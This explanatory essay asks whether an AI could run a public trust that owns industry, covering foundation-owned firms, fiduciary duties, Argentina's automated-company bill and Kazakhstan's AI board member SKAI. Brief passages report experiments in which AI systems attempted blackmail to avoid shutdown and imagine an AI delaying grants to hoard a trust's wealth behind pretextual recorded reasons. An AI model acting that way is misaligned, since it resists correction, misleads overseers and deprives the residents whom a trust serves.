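# Could an AI run a public trust that owns industry?

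## What a public trust does and what it would mean for an AI to run one

A public trust is a body that holds assets for the public or for a public purpose. It may be a charitable trust, a foundation, a non-profit company or a state holding fund, which is a state-owned body that owns shares in companies on the state's behalf. (The phrase can also mean public confidence or a legal doctrine about natural resources, but neither is relevant here.) Many such bodies hold land, cash or a spread of investments. Some control breweries, steel mills and drug companies, and their decisions affect where many people work.

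Today those decisions are made by a governing body of trustees or directors. Trustees hold and manage property for others or for a purpose, and are accountable for how they do it. Directors have much the same job. Advances in AI have raised the question of whether a computer system could do this work, either alongside people or in their place. Answering that question requires some understanding of what the work involves and what keeps the people who now do it honest.

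### How a trust comes to own industry

In northern Europe, foundations usually come to own companies through a gift. A founder who is nearing retirement and doesn't want to sell the company or rely on heirs gives the controlling shares to a foundation, whose charter commits its board to keeping the company going. In Denmark the gift must be irrevocable. The founder picks the first board, and after that the board usually picks its own members, though the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the entire board of the foundation that controls the Carlsberg brewery. Hansmann and Thomsen report in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2018) that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies.

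One of them is the Novo Nordisk Foundation, whose companies make insulin, the weight-loss drug Wegovy and industrial enzymes. The foundation's *Annual Report 2025* lists total group assets of 955 billion Danish kroner and an average full-time staff of 114,156. Its holding company has over a quarter of the share capital in the two main businesses, Novo Nordisk and Novonesis, but more than 70% of the votes, because each preferred share carries ten votes and each ordinary share one, according to Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group*. The foundation's wealth is also concentrated in Novo Nordisk. The holding company's assets fell by 34% in 2025, to $107.3 billion, mostly because Novo Nordisk's market value dropped, according to BioSpace's *Novo Holdings assets fell 34% in 2025 as its namesake drugmaker struggled*.

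Charitable trusts can come to own an industrial group in the same way. Members of India's Tata family endowed the trusts that now hold 66% of Tata Sons, the parent of businesses ranging from steel to software. Tata Group reports that these companies had revenue of more than $180 billion in 2024–25 and employ over a million people.

Such arrangements are rare in the United States because tax law has, since 1969, barred private foundations from owning more than 20% of the voting shares in any business. One that remains is the Milton Hershey School Trust, which for nearly a century has held most of the votes in the Hershey Company, North America's largest listed confectioner. The rule does not apply to non-profit hospital groups, in which a non-profit parent controls a separately incorporated hospital and often a health insurer. Hansmann and Thomsen liken this structure to the Danish one.

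A state can acquire industry without a donor by building a company or nationalising one, or it can keep one it already runs. Kazakhstan's central government owns some 700 enterprises, directly or through holding companies such as the fund Samruk-Kazyna, according to a review by the OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes standards for state-owned companies. Kazakh law gives several reasons for the state to be in business, including national security, monopoly and weak competition. But the reviewers found no single document that states what the country wants from owning these companies, and they concluded that this leaves much to the president's discretion.

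Some proposals would also bring AI companies themselves under this kind of ownership. US Senator Bernie Sanders would use a one-time tax to move half of their shares into a sovereign wealth fund. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* argues instead for purpose trusts, which serve a stated purpose rather than named people.

### What the governing body decides

The governing body's job is to make a few large decisions: who leads the companies, how to vote the shares, where to invest, whether to sell, how much income to give away and to whom, and what the trust's purpose requires when circumstances change.

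At Novo the foundation's board elects the directors of the holding company, which nominates two members for each operating company's board and casts the controlling votes. Events in 2025 showed how much power this gives the foundation. In May, after talks with the foundation, Novo Nordisk's board announced that it would replace the chief executive. By October the foundation wanted a wider change to the board than the directors would accept. Nordic Life Science's *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave* quotes a statement from the board's chair, which cited the foundation's "control of the majority of votes" and called a shareholders' meeting. At that meeting, on 14 November, shareholders elected a new board led by the foundation's own chair. The foundation concedes that having one person in both posts goes against the group's governance principles, and intends the arrangement to last no more than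 two or three years.

A fund's wealth gives it much less power over a company when it lacks voting control. Norway's state fund is worth $2 trillion, but it held only 1.6% of Novo Nordisk, and when it had concerns about shareholder protection, it only abstained on the new chair's re-election (Chopping, 2026, *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*).

The Novo foundation's board also sets the framework for investment, decides how much income to hold back in case the companies need new capital, and awards grants. In 2025 it awarded 2,206 grants worth 10.9 billion kroner. The board has less freedom to sell, because the foundation must keep control of both main companies. Many Danish charters contain a similar rule. In Kazakhstan, the government and the president together approve the list of state companies that nobody may sell.

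Interpreting the purpose takes the most judgment of these tasks. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which Hansmann and Thomsen regard as typical, puts the continuation and development of its companies first. The foundation supports charitable causes only "in so far as this purpose is fulfilled", so the board has to judge when a company is secure enough for the giving to start. A sharper version of this problem has split the Tata group. India's central bank has told Tata Sons to comply with rules that include listing its shares on the stock market. Noel Tata, who chairs the trusts, objects that a listing would pull the group towards commercial returns at the expense of philanthropy, according to National Herald's *Tata Sons board backs listing, rejects Noel Tata's restructuring plan*. The company's board thinks that his alternative, a reorganisation, would leave less money for new projects.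 Both sides can claim to serve the trusts' aims, and the word "philanthropic" is too broad to settle which of them is right.

Sometimes the purpose itself can change. The AI company Anthropic has a purpose trust whose trustees gain, over time, the power to elect a majority of the company's directors. Their job is to ensure that the company combines profit with developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes several ways to amend the arrangement, one of which lets a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. The three lawyers, who advised Anthropic on the design, call this route a failsafe, though it also means that the trustees do not have final control over their own mandate.

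None of this involves running plants. Economists separate "decision management", which is proposing a course of action and carrying it out, from "decision control", which is approving the proposal and monitoring the results. Novo's operating companies have their own boards, which are responsible for management and operations, and so do Tata's. This separation may do some good. Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 foundation-owned Danish firms and scored each foundation on features that lead its board to view the company as a detached owner would. Firms whose foundations scored higher performed better. This is a correlation, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data which mechanism produces it.

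Separation also means that a trust can own most of a company and still be overruled by the company's board. Tata Sons' articles give the two largest trusts three of the five seats on the committee that recommends a chairman. The sitting chairman, N Chandrasekaran, declined a third term, and in August 2026 the larger trust began to set up that committee, according to Mint's *Tata Trusts starts process to find successor for Tata Sons chairman* (2026). On 17 September the company's board reappointed him anyway. Noel Tata was the only director who opposed the reappointment.

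### Fiduciary duties and who enforces them

People who manage property or companies for others owe fiduciary duties, chiefly loyalty and care. The duty of loyalty means trustees may not use their position for their own gain or let a conflict of interest influence a decision. The duty of care means they must inform themselves and give the matter proper attention. A trustee who studies the figures and has no personal stake in the outcome has usually met both duties, even if the decision is bad.

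Someone must be able to enforce these duties, and with a public trust it is not obvious who. The beneficiaries of a family trust can sue. A public trust may have no named beneficiaries, or several million with a small interest each, so the law tends to give the job to an official, such as a state attorney general in the United States or a charity regulator in many other places. In Denmark, private parties generally have no right to sue over mismanagement, and the regulator checks only whether a foundation obeys the law and its charter. It may replace board members for gross violations, but not for poor management or low profits, and Hansmann and Thomsen knew of one recent case in which it had done so. Delaware law allows a purpose trust to name its own enforcers. Anthropic's trust names the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough.

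A legislature, a regulator and a court have all become involved in the Tata dispute, with mixed results. In September 2025 the government of Maharashtra, the state where the trusts are registered, capped the share of trustees who may serve for life, and the legislature ratified the change that December. The regulator had not asked for the rule, according to Hindustan Times' *State regulator didn’t propose the rule that froze Tata Trust board*. But on 15 May 2026 the state's charity commissioner invoked it to bar the board of the Sir Ratan Tata Trust, which holds 23.56% of Tata Sons, from meeting, so the trust cannot vote its shares. In November the trust's lawyer said it could not answer a former trustee's allegations about trustees' financial interests because a reply would violate the order, according to Mint's *SRTT tells charity commissioner its order ‘tied hands’ on Mehli reply*. Two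 other Tata trusts have sued over Chandrasekaran's reappointment. The Bombay High Court refused to halt the next Tata Sons board meeting and set a hearing for January 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Bombay HC refuses to stall Tata Sons board meet amid dispute* (2026).

An ordinary company relies less on officials and judges because its shareholders can vote the directors out. They can also sell their shares, which lowers the price and may attract a buyer who will replace the management. Directors and managers may also hold shares. When a foundation's board appoints its own members, nobody outside can vote the directors out or buy control from them, and their pay does not rise with profits. The remaining checks are the directors' duties, whoever can enforce them, and the directors' own conscience. State funds do have an owner who can dismiss people, but the danger there is that the owner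 will do so too readily. OECD reviewers noted frequent dismissals of Kazakh chief executives after announcements by the president.

Hansmann and Thomsen cite studies from Denmark, Germany and Sweden that found foundation-owned companies about as profitable, on average, as other companies. The comparison is imperfect because foreign buyers tend to take the most profitable Danish rivals off the stock exchange and so out of the data, and smaller foundation-owned firms do seem to lag. Still, such light enforcement cannot explain even an average record. Hansmann and Thomsen's preferred explanation is that directors come to identify with the role the founder left them. If they are right, these institutions work in good part because of a human attachment, and we can't assume that an AI in the same role would have it or anything with the same effect.

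### Three degrees of power and one furnace

An AI could have one of three degrees of power on a governing body. As an adviser, it analyses and recommends, and people vote. As a voting member, it casts a vote that counts the same as any other member's. As a sole decider, it makes the decisions itself, most likely as an AI agent, a system that takes actions over many steps rather than only answering questions.

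Opinion on how far to go divides roughly along the same lines. Some argue for full control, on the ground that an AI could govern such an institution more competently and more honestly than people do. Others would give it a seat beside human members, so that each could catch the other's mistakes. Others again hold that public office belongs to people, and would let an AI advise at most. (Whether the law lets an AI be a trustee at all is a separate matter.)

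Suppose that a trust owns a power utility, a port and a steelworks on behalf of a region's 2 million residents, and has seven trustees. The steelworks' oldest furnace needs an expensive repair, and the managers propose to close it instead. They know the furnace far better than any trustee. But the closure would end several hundred jobs, deprive the utility of a large customer and the port of ore shipments, and free money that the trust could spend on the region. No manager at the steelworks has the authority to weigh all of these effects, so the proposal goes to the trust.

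If the AI is an adviser, the seven trustees read its forecast, debate it and vote. The duty of care stays with them, and "the system recommended it" would be a poor defence if they had not examined the recommendation. The AI can still have a lot of influence, particularly if it also chooses which figures they see.

If the AI held one of the seven seats, its vote would usually change nothing, but it would decide whether the furnace closes if the six people split evenly. Single votes do decide matters on real boards. Mint's *Casting vote makes a comeback, Tata Sons votes for IPO plan* recounts that on 30 November 2026 five of Tata Sons' six directors backed the stock-market listing, but the two directors nominated by the trusts disagreed, and the chairman used a casting vote to carry the plan. The trusts are contesting that use of the casting vote in court. In the invented region, if the AI's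 vote had closed the furnace, residents who wanted to know why could ask the six people, three of whom had voted against closing it.

If the AI were the sole decider, it would vote the trust's shares but would not run the furnace itself. If the steelworks' board refused to close the furnace, the AI could elect a new board. Residents would have no human trustee to lobby or shame. A regulator with powers like the Danish one could step in if the closure broke the law or the trust's deed, but not if it was merely a mistake. In that case, whether anyone could reverse the decision or remove the AI would depend on what the founders had written into the deed before they handed over control.

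## The case for giving an AI full control

A governing body with nobody on it to lobby also has nobody on it to bribe. That is the attraction for people who would give an AI full control, and their argument runs in four steps:

1. Human trustees enrich themselves, do favours for friends, tire of the work and drift away from the founder's purpose.
2. An AI has no family to provide for and no bank account to fill.
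3. It can read every document the companies produce and record a reason for every decision.
4. So an AI would serve the trust's purpose better than people do.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has made a similar argument about companies. In *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), a reply to a critic, he recalls an Isaac Asimov story in which voters suspect that a candidate is a robot. The robot never sleeps, lies or loses its temper, and Milei asks why we shouldn't try one.

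### Self-dealing and loyalty

Human trustees have long been criticized for putting their own interests ahead of the trust's, and the duty of loyalty exists to prevent this. Suppose one of the seven trustees in the invented region owns land beside the steelworks that would be worth more if the furnace closed. The duty helps only if somebody finds out about the land. An AI owns no land, has no relatives who need jobs at the port, and won't rush through a repair estimate at the end of the week.

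Some trustees do enrich themselves, but nobody knows how many, because so few people are in a position to catch them. The Danish regulator hardly ever removes a board member, which could mean that foundation boards are honest or that nobody is checking. Foundation-owned companies earn respectable profits on average, which suggests that trustees are not taking large sums from them, but a grant to a friend's institute would not show up in those profits.

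The company that supplies the AI has private interests, even if the AI itself has none. It may want a site with a large grid connection for its next data centre, and a closed steelworks would provide one. Training the system on the supplier's own view of how best to use land and electricity might be enough to make it favour closure, without anyone ordering it to. Such a conflict of interest could affect the whole governing body and every other trust that used the same system, whereas a trustee with a conflict controls one vote in seven.

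The AI may also have aims of its own. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents already pursue goals that differ from those of their makers and users, because the goals emerge from a mixture of training, instructions and stored memories that nobody fully controls. They cite experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. A system that acts to keep itself running has something very like a private interest, even if it can't keep money for itself.

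If neither problem arose, an AI with no conflicts of interest might meet the legal duty of loyalty. But a founder also wants someone who will work out what the purpose requires when the charter is vague, and stick to it when that is expensive. An AI would not need to feel a human director's attachment to the role if it reliably behaved as though it did. Its reliability would need separate evidence, though, because having no personal financial interests would not prove it.

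The claim that an AI would read everything and record its reasons is the easiest to accept. No human trustee reads everything. Still, the managers who want to close the furnace also write most of the documents about it, and a recorded reason is useful only if it is the AI's real reason. Pablo Serdán, a lawyer whom Pessarini quotes in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, doubts that anyone could fully audit an organisation run by opaque algorithms.

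These advantages also don't require giving the AI control. An AI adviser could read the same files, publish the same reasons, and point out that a trustee owns the land next door. Supporters of full control can reply that self-interested trustees would ignore the adviser. That is a good reply if most of the board is corrupt, but if only one trustee in seven is, the other six can act on the advice.

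### Amoral drift

Drift, unlike theft, can happen to a board of honest people. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, summarises an account by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales of how it happens in companies, which they call "amoral drift". A company might keep a river clean at some cost to its profits. A bidder who intends to pollute can then afford to offer the shareholders a high price for their shares. Many of them would prefer a clean river, but each owns so little of the company that none feels responsible for the outcome, and they sell. Directors who see this coming start polluting first to keep control. Even without a bidder, directors tend to believe that the law obliges them to maximise the value of the shares, which Hart and Zingales regard as a misunderstanding.

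The proposed remedies for this kind of drift all take power away from ordinary shareholders. A founder can write the commitment into the company's charter, give some shares extra votes, or hand control to an entrenched board like that of a charitable foundation. A public trust with a controlling stake is therefore already one of these remedies. No bidder can take over Novo Nordisk against the wishes of the foundation that controls it, whoever sits on the foundation's board, so replacing the board members with an AI would add no protection against this drift.

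But missions can erode in other ways. The Harvard chapter argues that the main threat at AI companies comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees, suppliers and others with a large stake in future profits. In November 2023 the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI and one of its suppliers. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left.

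An AI might not have stood firm either. It would have had no reputation in Silicon Valley to protect and no friends on the staff, but the employees could still have left, and a board that holds out until the company is empty hasn't served its mission. Some of what looks like weakness in human boards is a response to facts that an AI would also face.

The argument is stronger where drift starts with the trustees. Members come and go, and each generation interprets the charter according to what it finds sensible. An AI could in principle apply one interpretation for fifty years, but only if it remained the same AI, and developers replace their models every few months. If the trust kept an old model for continuity, it would soon be running its companies with obsolete software, but each upgrade would give it a new trustee. The Harvard chapter raises a similar concern about human trustees, since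 Anthropic's serve one-year terms, which may be too short for them to identify with the role.

Enforcers like Anthropic's stockholders would also do little to deter an AI from drifting towards profit. As the chapter points out, they might sue a trustee who harmed the company, but presumably not one who let it pursue a dangerous strategy that made money.

### Milei's argument from limited liability

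Milei set out his proposal in the Financial Times on 4 June 2026, after his government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), Argentina would leave AI unregulated, tax companies lightly and create a legal category for "non-human corporations". AI agents or robots would run these companies, which would not need human shareholders.

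The argument for the new category starts from history. As the Buenos Aires Times (2026) recounts, Milei compared the present to 1602, when the Dutch East India Company introduced limited liability to the world. An investor in a limited company can lose the money they put in but not their house, so people become willing to fund ventures that they cannot watch closely. An organisation that runs on software may not offer this protection. Milei's argument, as Weeks summarises it in *An AI for a CEO?*, draws on a US lawsuit, Sarcuni v. bZx DAO. Hackers had stolen money from an organisation built on blockchain code, and the court let the victims pursue holders of its voting tokens as though they were partners in a firm, each personally liable for its debts. Few people would want to invest on those terms. (Legal personality may not require a new law, since Bayern (2016) argued that autonomous systems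 could already make use of existing US company forms.)

Four days after Milei's article, the historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper. His column was titled "We should not grant legal personhood to AI agents", according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026). He warned that legal status would be an all-purpose key to financial, economic and political systems, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. He expected AI companies to become experts in legal loopholes, and the law to have difficulty deterring them because nobody can send an AI to prison. Harari also gave a different account of the Dutch East India Company, which burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region as a private empire.

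Milei gave his fullest answer on 18 June. He argued that if AI-run firms are riskier than ordinary ones, the case for making them legal persons is stronger, because a legal person has assets in its own name that a victim can claim. He added that human managers look for loopholes too, and that nobody wanted to abolish companies as a legal form after Enron. Milei also thought Harari was inconsistent about deterrence. Harari had written that an AI would treat bankruptcy as death and do everything it could to avoid it. Milei replied that, in that case, an AI has more to lose than a human executive and should be keener to stay within the law.

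The argument about assets is the strongest of these, but it is incomplete. Making the company a legal person gives victims something to sue, but limited liability caps what they can recover at what the company owns, and a company that owns very little can still do a great deal of harm. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that the people who profit from an AI could escape liability while those it injures sue a defendant with no money. Compulsory insurance or human oversight might prevent this, though according to the same paper, either would probably require substantial changes to existing law.

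Harari's two remarks on deterrence are compatible. A manager desperate to keep a company solvent can avoid doing harm or avoid getting caught, and the choice depends on how good the inspectors are. The same would be true of an AI. Milei concedes that nobody knows whether AI firms would take fewer risks than human ones, though he thinks it likely.

### The bill in Argentina's Senate

The bill is less radical than the article that promoted it. Article 14 covers any company that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operations. Such a company must include the word "Automatizada" in its name, according to El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*. Article 14's only provision on liability is that the company answers with its own assets for harm its systems cause.

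Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister promoting the bill, told senators that an automated company would have all the duties of an ordinary one, with software or robots handling operations. He saw no reason to expect such companies to be less safe, as Ybarra reports in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (2026). By this description, the humans such a company lacks are its workers. Diego Duprat, a law professor and co-author of the bill, told reporters that automated companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers.

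Experts disagree about whether the company's board could also have no humans. CNA reported in July 2026 that an automated company would need a human administrator, who could use AI to make decisions but would have to supervise the results. Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires read the bill's original text as letting AI agents fill a company's board, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial*. If CNA's account is right, the bill would give an AI much less than full control.

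The bill also recognises decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, in which code on a blockchain applies the rules and members can vote with digital tokens. Even a DAO would need a human representative, and a human promoter would have unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. Alejandro Ramírez, head of the government's companies inspectorate, defended the design in the Senate. He said that protocols are amoral and that a protocol programmed to obey the law will always obey it, according to Infobae's *Bullrich anunció cambios a la iniciativa de Sturzenegger sobre Sociedades* (2026). That is a fair description of a fixed script, at least where the law is simple enough to put into code, but not of AI agents. The Buenos Aires computer scientists warn that nobody can guarantee that present AI systems will keep to a given goal or rule in every situation.

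The bill draws on an academic paper by Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic, but leaves out most of his safeguards. As Pessarini describes it, Kargieman's proposal included supervisory bodies, insurance, a committee of people jointly liable with the company, and a switch to turn the system off, none of which the bill specifies. The omissions matter because each safeguard makes up for a weakness in limited liability. Insurance would pay victims after the company's own money ran out. Committee members would risk their own money, which would give them a reason to watch the system closely, and they could use the switch to turn it off if they saw a problem.

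Kargieman has also told senators that autonomous companies need more regulation than traditional ones, according to a letter from more than thirty civil-society organisations described in Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026). Jorge Capitanich, an opposition senator, asked for several similar protections at the first hearing in June. They included a minimum level of assets, compulsory insurance for high-risk activities, technical audits and meaningful human review, according to El Litoral's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. In their letter, the civil-society organisations count seventeen minimum conditions put to the government at that hearing and complain that it rejected them all.

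The government has since made some concessions. In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that somebody would have to take responsibility for an automated company. According to La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado*, she wanted the administering body to include at least one "legal person" competent to control automated systems, which could mean another company. But she also promised "concrete, physical, human" control, and El Cronista later reported that Sturzenegger had agreed to a new draft that would require identifiable human beings. The civil-society groups and the country's main industrial association still want the articles on automated companies and DAOs deleted.

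In early October the bill was still before the Senate. At their last ordinary session, in late November, senators dealt with electoral reform, gambling addiction and rural vandalism, among other matters, according to Perfil's *Vandalismo rural y bullying*. The ordinary period closed on 30 November. The bill will have to wait until 2027 unless the president puts company law on the agenda of an extraordinary session.

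### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues arrive at a similar kind of company from a different starting point. They worry that when an AI agent does harm, courts may be unable to tell which AI did it, because agents can copy themselves, merge, work in swarms and vanish when a task is over. To hold somebody responsible, a court needs to connect the act to a human being, which the three scholars call "thin" identity. They think this will not be enough, because AI agents will do many things that no human ordered or could have prevented. The law will then have to influence the agents directly, which requires "thick" identity, a way to pick out a lasting entity with coherent goals that a penalty can affect.

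One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which can own property, make contracts and go to court. Identifiable humans own it and AIs run it. The owners give a secure digital certificate to a top-level AI manager, which can pass on limited permissions to other AIs. A contract or payment legally counts as the A-corp's only if it carries the certificate. Anyone harmed by a certified transaction can therefore trace it to the A-corp and then to its owners, who could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

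Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself. Whatever their goals, AIs need money, energy and above all computing power, and they would hold these resources through A-corps. A manager that gave wide permissions to an AI with different goals would risk losing the A-corp's resources, so managers would have a strong incentive to vet AIs before trusting them. A-corps whose managers did this badly would waste their resources and go out of business. Those that survived would act like single agents with assets to lose, and they would mostly obey the law to avoid paying damages, even if none of the AIs inside them cared about the law for its own sake.

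This is a more careful version of Milei's point about bankruptcy, and it also depends on detection, because damages deter only if somebody notices the harm and proves it. The certificate helps with proof, and Arbel has suggested that Argentina's bill require AI agents to carry a digital ID. Selection also takes time, and people would have to live with badly run A-corps until they failed.

Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to have goals that humans did not choose, which is why they want the managers to answer to human owners and to risk losing money. Their proposal therefore does not support the claim that an AI can be trusted because it wants nothing for itself.

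### From a profit-making firm to a public trust

The argument from self-dealing also applies to a public trust, where removing the temptation would matter somewhat more because there are often no shareholders to punish self-dealing.

Milei's argument about assets is much weaker for a public trust, because foundations and state funds generally hold assets in their own names already, and a victim can sue them without any new category of company. If an AI wrongly closed the furnace and a court awarded the workers compensation, the trust would pay it from the fund it holds for the region's 2 million residents. Unlike the investors who would bear such a loss in an ordinary company, the residents never chose to take the risk.

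Milei's confidence that AI companies would behave also rests on competition. He told Harari that he worries less about corporations, which have to compete, than about states, which hold a monopoly on power. He blamed the Dutch East India Company's conquests on the sovereign powers the Dutch state had given it. By that reasoning, he should worry about an AI in charge of a state holding fund, especially in a country like Kazakhstan, where monopoly is a legal ground for state ownership.

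A trust could easily adopt the A-corp's certificate. If it required one for every vote and payment, residents could find out which system had authorised the closure. The A-corp's human owner is harder to replace, because a purpose trust has no owner to whom a harmful act could be traced. A state fund is owned by the government, but the AI may have been put in charge to prevent government meddling.

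Selection by bankruptcy would hardly work. Novo's holding company was still very rich after its bad year in 2025, and a trust that owned a power utility with no competitors could govern itself badly for decades before the money ran out. The incentive to guard resources might even do harm, because a public trust exists partly to give its income away. An AI that needed the trust's wealth for its own goals would have a reason to delay grants, and could always record that the companies were not yet secure enough.

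## The case for an AI seat beside human members, and what happened where it was tried

An AI with one seat in seven could not hoard a trust's money on its own. If it argued that the companies were still too fragile for the trust to pay grants, the six human trustees could check its figures, disagree and pay them anyway. People who favour a mixed board hope to get most of what an AI is good at without trusting it with the whole institution.

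Supporters say an AI that had read every paper the board ever considered could point out, for example, that a steelworks' managers had promised the same savings from the same furnace nine years earlier. It could also check a proposal's figures against the companies' accounts during the meeting. It has no career to protect, so it might oppose a plan that a nervous director would let through. If it is wrong, the human members can outvote it, and they remain answerable for what the board decides.

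As with full control, an adviser could do nearly all of this, and the reply is again that a board can ignore advice. A vote is harder to ignore, because a chairman can leave a memo out of the meeting papers but has to count a vote, and the minutes will show that the AI opposed the plan. That is a reasonable point, but a trust's deed could require the board to publish the adviser's opinion and reply to it, which would have much the same effect.

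### How much one vote can do

The effect of the AI's vote depends on whether the number of human members is odd or even. Suppose that everyone votes, that a proposal needs more votes for than against, and that the chairman has no casting vote. If six people split 3–3, the AI can carry the proposal by voting for it, but if they back it 4–2, the AI can't stop it. If seven people approve a proposal 4–3, the AI can block it by voting against it and producing a tie, but if they reject it 4–3, the AI's support produces only a tie and the proposal still fails. So a founder who wants an AI that can block decisions but not push them through should seat it beside an odd number of people.

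The AI's vote is also more useful if the AI makes different mistakes from its colleagues. If three members are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 78% of the time. If one of them always copies another, the figure falls to 70%, because those two always form the majority. An AI that learned how to vote from a board's own minutes could come close to copying its colleagues.

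### SKAI and Samruk-Kazyna

Kazakhstan's government, the only shareholder of the state fund Samruk-Kazyna, elected an AI system called SKAI (short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the fund's board on 26 September 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The fund presented SKAI to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at a technology forum the following week, and SKAI took part in its first meeting in October.

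Samruk-Kazyna's board oversees a fund whose assets Tokayev has put at $96 billion, according to Kemelova's *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (2026). The group includes the national railway, the oil and gas company KazMunayGas and the uranium producer Kazatomprom, and it accounted for 7.5% of the country's GDP in 2024, according to Kommersant's *В Казахстане задержали главу ФНБ «Самрук-Казына» по подозрению в коррупции*. The board's powers include pricing shares, buying or selling stakes of 10% or more in other companies, and settling the terms of large loans, as the lawyer Yersain Ospanov explains in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025).

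SKAI is built on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. The fund gave it the board's decisions since 2008, internal and external regulations, and other papers accumulated since the fund began. SKAI runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies, so that no data leaves the country, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025). In that announcement, Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, called the appointment a "quantum leap" in which people and technology begin to decide together. The prime minister's office went further, claiming that the accuracy and independence of SKAI's analysis significantly reduce the influence of human factors.

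Closed hosting is sensible for a system that reads confidential papers. The word "independent" is harder to justify, because the country's AI ministry owns the underlying model, a portfolio company owns the computer, the fund supplies the documents, and the prime minister chairs the board. A government that found SKAI too critical could have it adjusted instead of dismissing it. A human director who gave in to such pressure would at least know about it, and might tell somebody.

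At the launch, Tokayev said systems like this have great practical significance because they help optimise internal processes, according to NUR.KZ's *Токаеву показали виртуальных членов Совета директоров "Самрук-Қазына"* (2025). But Fergana News asked whether the appointment would help the fund or was simply a publicity stunt.

### The first meeting

The fullest public description of SKAI at work is the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The board reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of 2025. Bektenov stressed the importance of buying from Kazakh producers, and SKAI reported that such purchases had risen by 75%, from 411 billion tenge in the same period of 2024 to 721 billion. It also forecast that the year's total would be well above plan because of an order for locomotives.

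None of this needed a director, since any finance department could have calculated the percentage from the two totals. The figure was also good news about one of the chairman's own priorities, and boards readily accept that kind of news.

The same figures show 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in 2025, against 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. It is hard to see how 516 producers could have shared 414 contracts, so one of the numbers is probably wrong, perhaps only in the published summary. The government's account doesn't mention anyone at the meeting, including SKAI, asking about this.

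The account also doesn't cover how the fund chose its suppliers. Fourteen months after SKAI's election, Tokayev complained that 57% of the fund's noncompetitive purchases were deals between its own companies. Kemelova reports that he saw a clear conflict of interest in a fund that writes its own procurement rules, does the buying and checks its own compliance. An independent member with access to the fund's records would be well placed to raise such a conflict.

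### Six meetings of voting "for"

In January 2026 the fund's managing director for digitalisation told a government briefing that SKAI had taken part in six board meetings, each with three to seven items. SKAI produced its own conclusion on each item and voted accordingly. Like the other members, it had voted "for" on practically everything, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*.

Six meetings of that length add up to between 18 and 42 votes. A program that always voted yes would have had nearly the same record. Where the other members were all in favour too, removing SKAI's vote would not change the result.

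The voting record is consistent with several different explanations. The proposals may have been clearly good, since managers tend to settle disputes before a paper reaches the board. SKAI may have learned to approve proposals from the minutes of a board that usually approves them. Or the human members may have read SKAI's conclusions first and gone along with them, a known risk with machine advice, in which case SKAI would be the most influential member of the board.

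"Practically all" implies exceptions, and these are the votes worth knowing about. If SKAI opposed an item that the human members approved, or abstained on it, its written conclusion would show whether it had found a real problem, and the project's later results might show who was right. The fund would have to publish both the conclusion and the results.

The format of the meetings also limits what an AI member can contribute. Samruk-Kazyna's board met 21 times in 2025, but only five meetings were in person. In the other 16, members voted in absentia by sending in ballots. SKAI attended six of the seven meetings held after its election (the fund attributes its members' absences to "objective reasons"), so it must have taken part in at least one absentee vote. Supporters claim that one of the main advantages of an AI member is that it can check managers' figures while they are in the room,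 which it can't do in an absentee vote.

### The financial regulator's reply

QAMS, an association of minority shareholders, asked Kazakhstan's financial regulator whether the appointment was legal. The regulator replied that Article 54 of the law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons, meaning human beings, on a board of directors. The rule is mandatory and applies to every joint-stock company, whoever owns it. QAMS published the reply, and TASS reported it on 15 January 2026 in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*.

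The fund had already defended itself to QAMS by citing the separate law that governs Samruk-Kazyna, which provides that the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov finds this unpersuasive because the provision settles who elects the directors but not who is eligible. The same law provides that ordinary company law applies unless it states otherwise, and it contains no other rule on eligibility. If the fund were right, the government could presumably also elect another company to the board, which Kazakhstan's law does not allow, though rules in other countries vary. The regulator and Ospanov have a much stronger argument on this point.

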